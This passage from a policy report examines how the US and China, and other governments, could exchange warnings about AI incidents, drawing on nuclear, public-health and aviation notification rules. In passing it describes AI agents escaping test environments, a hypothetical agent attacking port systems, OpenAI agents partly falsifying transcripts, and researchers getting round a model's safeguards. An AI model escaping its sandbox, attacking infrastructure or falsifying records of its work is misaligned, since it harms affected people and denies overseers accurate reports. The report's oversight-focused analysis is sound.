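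Testing is complicated by the dispute over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The Next Web reported in September that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. A developer that sees thousands of probing questions from a Chinese customer can't easily tell whether the customer is checking the model's safety or copying its abilities, so it will probably block both activities.

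### How China watches its own developers

A company in China must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration before launching a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion. The standards committee TC260 set requirements for these assessments in 2024. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95 percent of those it is asked.

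These numbers are stricter than any in the American or European reporting laws, but they mostly cover content risks, such as banned political material, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could pass easily and still be able to break into a hospital's network. China's incident rules also wouldn't require the developer to report a model that escaped from a test without causing harm.

Other Chinese documents cover risks closer to those UK AISI tests for. The second version of TC260's AI safety governance framework, from September 2025, covers loss of control and help with weapons, though it is guidance, not law. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The laboratory tested Chinese and American models against it that summer and found that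 none crossed a red line. Those models are long out of date, but the exercise showed that a Chinese institute can assess American models and publish the results.

The November 2026 index by Qiao and colleagues is the closest thing to a Chinese-led comparison of countries. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference published it. The index's three leaders come from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge. Its 22 indicators, in six dimensions, cover arrangements in law, institutions, standards, evaluation, compliance, incident reporting, capacity building and international cooperation.

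Most of the 24 countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability. Few had stable arrangements for controlling model deployment or for governing data, supply chains and open-source models. There were also gaps in incident reporting, cross-border notification and joint exercises.

The compilers warn against treating the index as a ranking, so it does not support calling either China or the United States better prepared. It also leaves out military AI. The contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax as well as European groups such as SaferAI, a rare case of Chinese companies and foreign researchers using the same definition of an AI incident. DeepSeek, Moonshot and the three leading American developers are not listed as contributors.

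### Two versions of the September agreement

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but no regular talks followed. They met again shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the two sides held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations. At the end of the visit, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

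Xinhua published the Chinese text in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI as the seventh item. The White House published the American text in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both texts.

| | White House | China |
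|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence." Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference probably does no harm for now, but it could matter if someone later argues that an ordinary chatbot's failure isn't a "super intelligence" incident.

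The larger problem is what both texts leave out:

- **Which incidents count.** Berkowitz notes that neither the kinds of incident nor the kinds of notice are clear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken of serious incidents involving the sender's own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On that reading, an attack by an agent of unknown origin might not qualify.
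- **Who picks up.** Public statements don't name the staff on either side or explain what happens after an alert. Bessent's Treasury promoted the channel and China's Commerce Ministry announced the first dialogue, but neither is known for testing models.
- **How fast.** Bessent wants warnings to be prompt, but nobody has published a deadline in hours or days.
- **Whether anyone has to call.** The two governments agreed to create a channel. Neither text obliges them to use it.

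The dialogue benefits from being part of the trade talks because senior officials meet regularly, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it.

At the same summit, the two countries separately promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. An attack by an AI agent could look like a military operation in its first hours, so officials will need to decide which of the two lines to use, preferably before a crisis.

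### What followed in November

On 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing testing methods would be more useful than a general exchange of views, because it would make a later warning easier for officials to understand.

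Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI, but added that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The official Chinese account reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it doesn't mention guardrails (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

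None of these accounts mentions a separate session of the dialogue, a working channel or an office responsible for it. Officials may have met privately, or both governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the promised November exchange. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, which could cover the channel. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

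Relations over technology were worsening at the same time. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The House committee published its accusations the day after the leaders met.

### Why a government might stay silent or disbelieve a warning

A useful warning about an AI model often reveals what the model can do. Suppose an unreleased Chinese model escapes its test environment by exploiting a flaw that no human had found. If Beijing describes the incident, Washington learns that the model exists and roughly how good it is at hacking. Washington may also learn where the model ran. If it ran on rented American chips in a foreign data centre, the warning could lead directly to a new export restriction.

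Companies may keep the facts from their own governments because they fear lawsuits like California's against OpenAI. A Chinese developer would also have to consider the distillation dispute. If its agent failed in the same peculiar way as an American model, an honest report could be used as evidence that the developer had trained on that model's answers. That risk could discourage reports of shared failures, which developers in both countries would want to hear about early.

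Even a sincere warning may not persuade the other side, because both countries have publicly treated talk of AI danger as a trick. According to the ChinaTechNews.com article, Trump had called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese state-backed media had described warnings by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as fearmongering to help the United States. The tone had softened by the summit, but an official who receives an urgent message to pause a system will still wonder whether the pause would benefit the other country.

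An invented example shows how much this suspicion costs. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a serious American incident is under way, and expects Washington to warn it about 80 percent of real ones. If f is the chance of a warning when nothing has happened, the probability that a warning is true is

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × f).

With f at 2 percent, the warning is true with probability 68 percent, and Beijing would be foolish to ignore it. If Beijing suspects bluffing and puts f at 20 percent, the probability that the same warning is true falls to 17 percent. If Washington then adds evidence that it could provide for every true warning but fake for only one false warning in ten, the effective f drops back to 2 percent and the probability rises back to 68 percent.

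### One agent, two ports

Suppose that one night an AI agent breaks into the systems that schedule container cranes in Long Beach and Ningbo. American investigators find text in their logs that resembles the output of DeepSeek's V4. Chinese investigators recover the address of a server in Malaysia and part of the agent's software, which is an American open-source toolkit.

Each side now has a reason to suspect the other, but both clues are weak evidence because anyone in the world can download V4 or the toolkit. Bessent said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks, but the use of a Chinese model wouldn't show that the attackers are Chinese.

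Without a channel, Washington might blame China publicly while Beijing denied everything, and the agent would keep running. If there were a channel and someone to answer it, an American official could ask within hours whether China knew anything. A reply that the agent had also attacked Ningbo would suggest that Beijing was not behind the attacks, since a government is unlikely to sabotage its own port. The two sides could then combine the server's address, which the Chinese have, with the commands the Americans have, which show what the agent will try next. Malaysian police could switch the server off.

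Several things could go wrong with this call. Chinese officials may not want to admit that a major port was vulnerable, and they may prefer not to mention the Malaysian data centre if a Chinese company also rents chips there. If the channel covers only incidents involving a country's own models, each side might wait for the other to call, because neither knows whose agent it is.

Rather than seek an explanation, the Americans could ask only whether the commands went through DeepSeek's own paid service, which DeepSeek's logs would show. A yes would probably lead to a customer account. A no would point to a downloaded copy, whose logs only the person running it would have. Beijing could answer yes or no without handing over any records, and could ask Washington the same kind of question about an American developer's service.

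### The value of a thin channel

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, accept that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but they argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the two governments should keep talking. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggests an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy. Officials who talk regularly about minor matters will find it easier to talk in a crisis, even if the written agreement stays as short as it is now.

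Recent history supports the case against relying on the channel. China has refused contact during disputes even though both countries had working phone lines. In August 2022, it suspended several military contacts after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, it declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

A channel also improves only one of the eight steps between noticing an incident and acting on it, namely getting the report to a foreign authority. If it raises that step's success rate from 50 to 90 percent and the other seven steps each work nine times in ten, the success rate of the whole chain rises from 24 to 43 percent, a worthwhile gain. If the other steps each work six times in ten, the same improvement raises it from 1.4 to 2.5 percent. The second case looks closer to the truth for the US and China, since neither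 country clearly obliges developers to report an agent's harmless escape, and a government can't pass on what its own companies haven't told it.

The channel could create false comfort mainly by leading officials in Washington to treat silence as a sign that Chinese laboratories had had no accidents. Nobody there would have done so before September, but once a channel exists, it is tempting to assume that Beijing would have called. The channel still seems worth having, because it costs almost nothing and the port example shows how one short answer could prevent a serious mistake. A monthly test message would show whether anyone answers, and would do more for the channel's credibility than another joint statement.

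### Checks that don't depend on trust

Some technical methods would let each side verify parts of the other's account. In the port case, both governments can download V4 and calculate how likely it is to produce the text in the American logs, compared with other models. If V4 makes each word 5 percent more likely on average than a rival model does, it is about 130 times more likely to produce a given 100-word passage (1.05¹⁰⁰). Chinese analysts could repeat the calculation without trusting the Americans, provided they accepted that the text was genuine. The result is less reliable if investigators don't know what prompt the agent received. Models can also be hard to tell apart if one was distilled from another, because a distilled model tends to write like its source. Even when the method identifies the model, it doesn't identify the person who used it.

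Logs are harder to verify, because one side holds them and could edit them. A hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the file, offers some protection. When a government sends an alert, it could include the hash of the developer's logs while keeping the logs secret. If it later shows an excerpt, the other side can check that nobody changed it after the alert. With a tree of hashes, checking one entry in a log of a million takes about 20 codes (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20). However, a hash doesn't prove that the log was accurate when the hash was made. A hash of the transcripts that OpenAI's agents had partly falsified would have shown only that nobody had changed the false entries since.

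Verification is hardest, and would be most useful, for unreleased models. Qiao and colleagues want countries to coordinate their checks on whether developers keep their safety commitments, and a rival government would want to do this without seeing a company's secrets. In principle, a sealed computer could run an American model on a set of Chinese test questions and release only the score, keeping the weights hidden from the testers and the questions hidden from the developer.

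Both sides would have to trust the chip inside the sealed computer, and its designer could have given it a way to leak the weights or change the score. The best candidates are the kind of American chips that Washington is trying to keep out of China. A simpler version with a public test set and an open-weight model needs no special hardware, and CAISI and a Chinese institute could try it whenever their governments allowed. If they published their scores for V4 side by side, each would at least learn how far to trust the other's results before they had to discuss a model that only one of them could see.

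## How nuclear safety and public health handle warnings across borders

In September 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union, which trusted each other no more than the United States and China do now, signed a treaty obliging them to warn other countries about nuclear accidents. Nearly every government has since accepted a similar duty for dangerous disease outbreaks. Governments agreed to each rule after one of them had kept quiet about a disaster, and later events have shown how well each rule works.

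### Three days in April 1986

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:24 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government made no public announcement until 9 p.m. on Monday, almost 68 hours later, when a television newsreader read out a four-sentence statement. The statement, which Time magazine printed in full, named the plant and admitted damage to a reactor but didn't mention radiation.

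By then Swedish scientists had largely worked out what had happened. On Monday morning a radiation monitor at the Forsmark nuclear plant, on Sweden's east coast, went off as workers passed through it. The Swedes suspected a leak at Forsmark itself, and about 600 people left the site, according to RFE/RL.

The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) reports that the institute heard from Forsmark at about 10 a.m. A research centre 200 km down the coast soon reported abnormal levels too, and colleagues in Finland and Denmark confirmed that they were seeing the same thing. At 12:15 the news reached Sweden's defence research institute, which analysed an air filter from Stockholm. The proportions of radioactive isotopes showed that a reactor accident had happened somewhere. Sweden's weather service calculated every morning where the air over Stockholm had come from,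 and that day it had come from the western Soviet Union. At about 1 p.m. the defence researchers passed on a list of five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl, some six hours before the announcement in Moscow, allowing for the time difference.

Even this evidence didn't identify the plant. Jensen and Lindhe, in *Monitoring the fallout*, recall that suspicion fell first on Ignalina in Lithuania, which is much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl is. That day, Sweden's embassy in Moscow asked whether there had been an accident and got a denial, according to a Swedish meteorologist who spoke to the Kyiv Post.

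Sweden had built its instruments for other purposes. The air filters belonged to a network that checked whether countries obeyed nuclear test bans, and 25 ground stations dated from the years of weapons fallout around 1960. Some of those stations recorded rising radiation on Sunday, but apparently nobody looked at the readings until Forsmark raised the alarm.

### What the nuclear convention requires

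In early May, Hans Blix, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), flew to Moscow. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Gaining Control at Chernobyl, Panel Says* reported that the Soviets had agreed to send other countries' nuclear authorities, but not the public, daily readings from seven stations along the Soviet Union's western border.

Experts from 62 countries drafted a treaty between 21 July and 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted it on 26 September, five months after the explosion. Fischer, in a history of the IAEA, writes that the two conventions they approved that day set a speed record for agreements between governments. The treaty now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a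 Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

The negotiators based their draft on guidelines for reporting accidents, which the IAEA had published in 1984 with Soviet help. Those guidelines had not produced a prompt warning in April. When reporters asked Blix what a treaty would have changed, he replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation" (Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986)).

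The treaty text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a country to "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any state that an accident may physically affect, giving the accident's nature, time and location. It sets no deadline in hours. The country must then promptly supply whatever it knows about the cause, the quantity and composition of the release, the weather, and how the release is likely to develop. Each party must also name a contact point available at all hours.

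The duty applies only if radioactive material has escaped or probably will, and if it may cross a border in amounts that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The country where the accident happens makes that judgement, which is a serious weakness. Boris Shcherbina, who had led the Soviet government's inquiry, explained the delay by saying that officials had not understood the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would leave the country. If that was true, the treaty might not have required a warning on the first day.

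The Netherlands proposed a better test, under which countries would report any accident that leads to an emergency response outside the plant's perimeter. Officials can tell whether that has happened without forecasting the wind. The conference referred this and similar proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion.

The treaty also leaves out nuclear weapons. During the drafting, both superpowers agreed that it would cover military reactors, including those on submarines, but the great powers reportedly opposed including weapons tests (Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl's Legacy*). The five nuclear-armed states separately pledged to disclose weapons accidents likely to affect a neighbour. Countries may report other accidents under Article 3, and may mark the details they supply as confidential.

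### Fukushima and the ruthenium cloud

The worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl happened at Fukushima in Japan, after an earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011. According to IAEA (2011), the earthquake struck at 05:46 UTC. The IAEA's seismic centre alerted the agency's emergency staff at 06:42, and they reached Japan's official contact point at 07:21. Member states received a first message at 08:06, two hours and twenty minutes after the earthquake.

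The system was fast, but it began with the IAEA calling Japan. Japan then supplied its information under Article 3, which is voluntary, and did not invoke the treaty's main duty even for an accident of this size. This probably made little practical difference, because the accident had worldwide attention and 37 other countries sent the IAEA their own radiation measurements.

No one admitted responsibility for a smaller release in 2017. In late September and early October, monitoring stations in several European countries detected very small quantities of ruthenium-106, a by-product of nuclear fission. A later study named Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses used nuclear fuel, as the most likely source, but Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, has always maintained that no incident took place at any of its facilities (World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium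 release*).

In July 2018 ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, regretted that an international commission had reached no joint conclusion about the 2017 ruthenium release. Four of the commission's European members were still waiting for a Russian institute to answer their technical questions. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, measured stable isotopes in air filters from before, during and after the release and found them consistent with a civilian source. Investigators could say roughly where the material came from and what kind of work had produced it, but they couldn't make anyone explain the accident. The amounts abroad were so small that the treaty may not have required a warning.

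### From SARS to the 24-hour rule

SARS, a new and often fatal form of pneumonia, appeared in Guangdong in southern China in November 2002. The International Health Regulations then in force required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report the outbreak. On 10 February 2003, the Beijing office of the World Health Organization (WHO) received an email about a strange contagious disease that had reportedly killed more than 100 people. The next day, China's health ministry reported 305 cases and five deaths. Later that month, an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. More than 8,000 people fell ill, and 774 died.

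Governments had been revising the regulations since 1995 without much urgency. After SARS they finished in two years. The new version, which they adopted in May 2005 and which took effect in June 2007, now binds 196 parties. It relies mainly on four questions instead of a short list of diseases:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
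4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Countries must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS. The questions also cover diseases that are too new to have a name and so could not be on a list.

WHO may also act on unofficial reports, such as a news story or an email like the one in 2003. It must first ask the country concerned to verify the report, and the country has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. If the country won't cooperate and the danger is great enough, WHO may tell other governments what it knows. People who send such reports get limited protection, because WHO may keep a source confidential only where this is "duly justified".

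Countries hide outbreaks for fear of losing trade and tourists. To reduce that fear, the International Health Regulations require any government whose extra restrictions significantly disrupt travel or trade to give WHO its scientific reasons within 48 hours. WHO can ask the government to reconsider the restrictions but can't penalise it.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

| Date | What happened |
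|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health authority sends hospitals an urgent notice about pneumonia of unknown cause, and the notice leaks online |
| 31 December | WHO learns of the cases from the authority's website and from media reports |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China for information |
| 3 January | China replies with details of 44 cases |
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome |
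| 13 January | Thailand reports the first confirmed case outside China |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| 22–23 January | WHO's emergency committee can't agree on whether to recommend declaring an emergency |
| 30 January | WHO declares an emergency, with 98 cases in 18 other countries |

The right to use unofficial sources worked, since WHO knew of the outbreak within about a day of the leak. The following month went much worse. In *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), an independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency at the committee's first meeting, on 22 January, eight days before it did. If cases were doubling every five days (an assumption for illustration), they would have roughly tripled in that time (2^(8/5) ≈ 3).

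The panel was just as critical of national governments. It called February 2020 a lost month because most governments waited to see what would happen even after WHO had issued its highest alert. It also found that the regulations held WHO back, and it wanted WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice.

Many governments restricted travel against WHO's advice. The clearest case of a country being penalized for reporting came in November 2021, when South African scientists announced the omicron variant. Britain announced a ban on flights from the region the same day, and many other countries followed. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at detecting variants. The bans gave health ministers elsewhere a reason not to announce new variants.

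Governments amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The amendments created a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency", required each country to name an authority responsible for the regulations, and set up a committee to help countries carry them out. They didn't give WHO either of the powers the panel had wanted. The United States rejected the amendments and has since left WHO.

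### What would carry over to frontier AI

Fallout gave Sweden evidence that Soviet officials could not withhold, and infected travellers gave Thailand similar evidence in 2020. AI models send no comparable physical evidence across borders. The posts on DseWiki are the nearest equivalent, but an agent can stay off the open web, and a dangerous test result may never leave the developer's computers. Online evidence is also easier to fake than fallout, because an agent can choose any username, while a reactor's operator can't choose the isotope ratios in a radioactive cloud.

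The Swedish case is encouraging in one respect, because the decisive instruments already existed for another purpose. Similarly, cloud companies, national cybersecurity agencies and large websites already record traffic to catch human intruders. Training their staff and adapting their software to recognise AI agents would probably cost much less than building a new monitoring network.

A bigger obstacle is that private companies hold the evidence. Both systems oblige governments to warn each other, which assumes that governments know what has happened or can find out quickly. The Soviet state ran the Chernobyl reactor in 1986. A private company ran Fukushima, but the IAEA's official contact point was the regulator that supervised it. Doctors in most countries must report certain diseases to a health authority. If a treaty had required the United States to report AI incidents within 24 hours,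 American officials could have complied in June 2026 without reporting DseWiki, because no federal law obliged OpenAI to tell them about it. For such a treaty to work, developers would also need to be required to report incidents to their governments, with a lower reporting threshold than California's.

The four health questions would be much easier to copy. The table applies them, slightly reworded, to the two OpenAI incidents, and the answers are judgements.

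| Question | DseWiki | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | No | Arguably |
| Is it unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes |
| Could it affect other countries? | Yes, it already had | Yes, developers worldwide use the site |
| Could it lead to trade restrictions? | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Must the government report it? | Yes | Yes |

Both incidents pass this test because an event can qualify without hurting anyone. Neither clearly met the harm thresholds in the EU's AI Act or California's law. A test like this would need regular revision, though. If agents repeatedly post on people's wikis, such posts will no longer be unexpected, and a reporting office might then hear nothing about a problem that is becoming common.

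No international body can do for AI what WHO did on 1 January 2020. The volunteers who found DseWiki took their evidence to Reuters, which had no right to an answer from anyone. An office with WHO's powers could have put the same evidence to the US government and expected a first reply within a day. That reply might have contained little, since the government would have had to ask OpenAI, but a formal question would have given officials a reason to do so. Setting up such an office wouldn't require developers to disclose anything new.

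Honest reporting can lead to penalties in AI too. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two models after a report that researchers had got round the safeguards of one of them. The order resembles a travel ban, but governments may have less reason to hide AI incidents than outbreaks. A travel ban hurts a whole country, while most penalties for an AI incident fall on one company. The company's government therefore has less to lose by passing on a warning, unless it regards the company as a national champion. However, the company has more reason to hide the incident from its government.

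The nuclear treaty avoided part of this problem by keeping warnings separate from compensation. West European governments put their losses from Chernobyl at hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly for contaminated food. The Soviet Union refused to consider paying, arguing that the food restrictions had been unnecessary and that no international mechanism existed to settle liability. That was hard on the farmers, but far fewer states would have signed a treaty that treated every warning as an admission of liability. Aviation goes further by protecting people who report their own mistakes.

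### Does agreement have to wait for a disaster?

Chernobyl and SARS came before the rules that might have limited their damage, and thalidomide came before countries pooled their reports of drug side effects. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect AI to follow the same pattern. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, they argue that the United States and China put national advantage first, that other countries are afraid of losing access to the technology, and that international bodies can't enforce anything, so rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too harmful. They don't want a crisis, but they want governments to prepare to use the opportunity it would create.

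They compare three past crises. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments tightened banking rules worldwide, because every major economy had suffered and central banks and finance ministries were already in place to act. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain then reformed how it handles cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act. They use COVID-19 to warn that even a huge crisis can lead to little change when countries dispute its origin and blame one another. They conclude that the pandemic left little or no lasting international structure. This is slightly harsh, since the health regulations were amended, but the amendments are modest for a disease with an official death toll above seven million.

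The history supports the call for preparation better than it supports the idea that crises produce agreement. Negotiators finished the nuclear treaty in months because they could start from the 1984 guidelines, and governments had been revising the health regulations for eight years when SARS hit. In both cases, the crisis gave them a reason to finish work that was already under way. Such examples also make crises look more productive than they are, because people forget the disasters that didn't lead to treaties.

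An AI disaster might be a poor basis for agreement by the criteria of Wilkinson and colleagues, who expect the best results when a crisis harms all major powers equally and its cause is beyond dispute. If an American company's AI agent shut down Chinese ports, the harm would be one-sided, and investigators might argue for months about whose agent it was. A crisis can also produce rules that fit it too closely. The nuclear treaty's duty to warn other countries depends on fallout crossing a border. That condition fits Chernobyl well, but Japan did not invoke the duty at Fukushima.

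Countries can also reach agreements without a catastrophe. In September 2026, six months after the paper appeared, the United States and China agreed to set up their AI incident channel, although the known incidents that summer had killed nobody. The agreement has little substance, so it is only weak evidence against the paper's argument, which is about binding and durable rules.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements in advance. They point out that the United States had fully drafted a proposal to gradually reduce the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. They also want AI safety institutes to have formal roles in a crisis and the money to carry them out. CAISI, with its small budget, is a long way from that. The International Network could start with a list of contacts who answer at any hour,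 which would cost much less. The nuclear treaty has required its parties to provide such contacts since 1986.

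## Proposals for shared reporting of AI incidents and near misses

A list of contacts available at any hour is useful only if governments have agreed on what to tell them. On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that interested countries try out a shared system for reporting AI incidents and near misses. They would first agree on categories of incident and which details to record, then look for a secure way to collect and exchange the reports.

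### Singapore's pilot

Wong proposed the incident-reporting pilot at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Finland and Norway. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that 22 countries and the European Commission attended. The same number had backed a September appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the participants were probably its signatories. The appeal had already called for governments to share reports of serious safety incidents.

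Wong reasoned that most of what is known about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers. Governments and businesses that use the models also encounter failures and near misses, but existing rules often don't require anyone to report them. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) adds that participation would be voluntary and that exchanges would respect security and commercial secrets. Companies could presumably join, since the invitation went to "interested parties" as well as countries, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026).

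The pilot reporting scheme for users would fill a gap, since the European and Californian duties fall on developers and mostly apply only when there is serious harm. But it would still miss many of the people who see an incident first, such as the moderator of DseWiki, who wasn't using OpenAI's models, or staff at a hospital that someone else's agent breaks into. The pilot would work better if it took reports from anyone an agent affects.

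The meeting didn't adopt the pilot. Finland and Norway announced that experts from interested countries would continue the discussion, but EconoTimes reports that they gave no timetable and didn't say that the pilot would go ahead.

Twelve days later, President Emmanuel Macron hosted leaders and AI companies in Paris. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories recognise the value of aligning how they classify incidents and of sharing timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents. They also want to include "material precursor signals of serious harm", which could cover near misses. They make no promise about a shared system beyond exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

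The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments on it. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined by the next day, but Singapore had not. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face also signed. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, although the United States didn't sign. China, Google and Meta didn't sign either.

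Norway's 12 November statement with Britain, which the Cabinet Office published, provides for exchanging knowledge of advanced systems' capabilities and risks but does not mention incident reports. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that frontier AI safety will be Norway's main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027. Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said that a UN summit in Barbados on 23 November had heeded the September appeal, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. None of these announcements provides the pilot with members, an office or a starting date.

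Singapore is a sensible country to lead a shared reporting system because it works closely with both Western and Chinese partners. In September its junior digital minister, Tan Kiat How, told a forum on ties with China that communication channels should stay open "even when competition is intense" (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

### How aviation collects near misses

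Wong compared the pilot with aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. Lee (2026) reports in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, had made a similar comparison in September.

The best-known confidential reporting system is in the United States and grew out of a near miss that too few people heard about. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an ambiguous clearance, descended too early and narrowly cleared a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for telling other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

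The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports. The process has four steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of an unsafe event.
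2. Two analysts read it within three working days. They may phone the reporter with questions.
3. NASA sends back the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. It also removes other identifying details.
4. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. Many of the anonymised reports go into a public database.

The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it waives the penalty for a pilot who filed a report within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had committed no others in the previous five years. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Singapore runs SINCAIR, a confidential reporting programme for its aviation industry.

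Wong's proposal leaves out aviation's duty to notify other countries. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, the country where a serious incident such as a near collision happens must promptly notify the countries where the aircraft is registered, where its operator is based, and where companies designed and built it. Those countries can send representatives to the investigation, whose only purpose is to prevent a repeat. For an incident involving an AI agent, the equivalent would be for the victim's country to notify the customer's country and the developer's country.

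Protections for people who report AI incidents would need to differ from those in aviation. A pilot mainly fears punishment by the regulator, while an engineer at an AI company who has seen an agent escape mainly fears punishment by the employer. A government's promise not to punish the engineer would therefore achieve little unless the government also stopped the company from doing so. The Paris signatories partly address this by promising whistleblowers confidential channels and freedom from "legal or professional retaliation".

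### What the OECD's monitor makes of DseWiki

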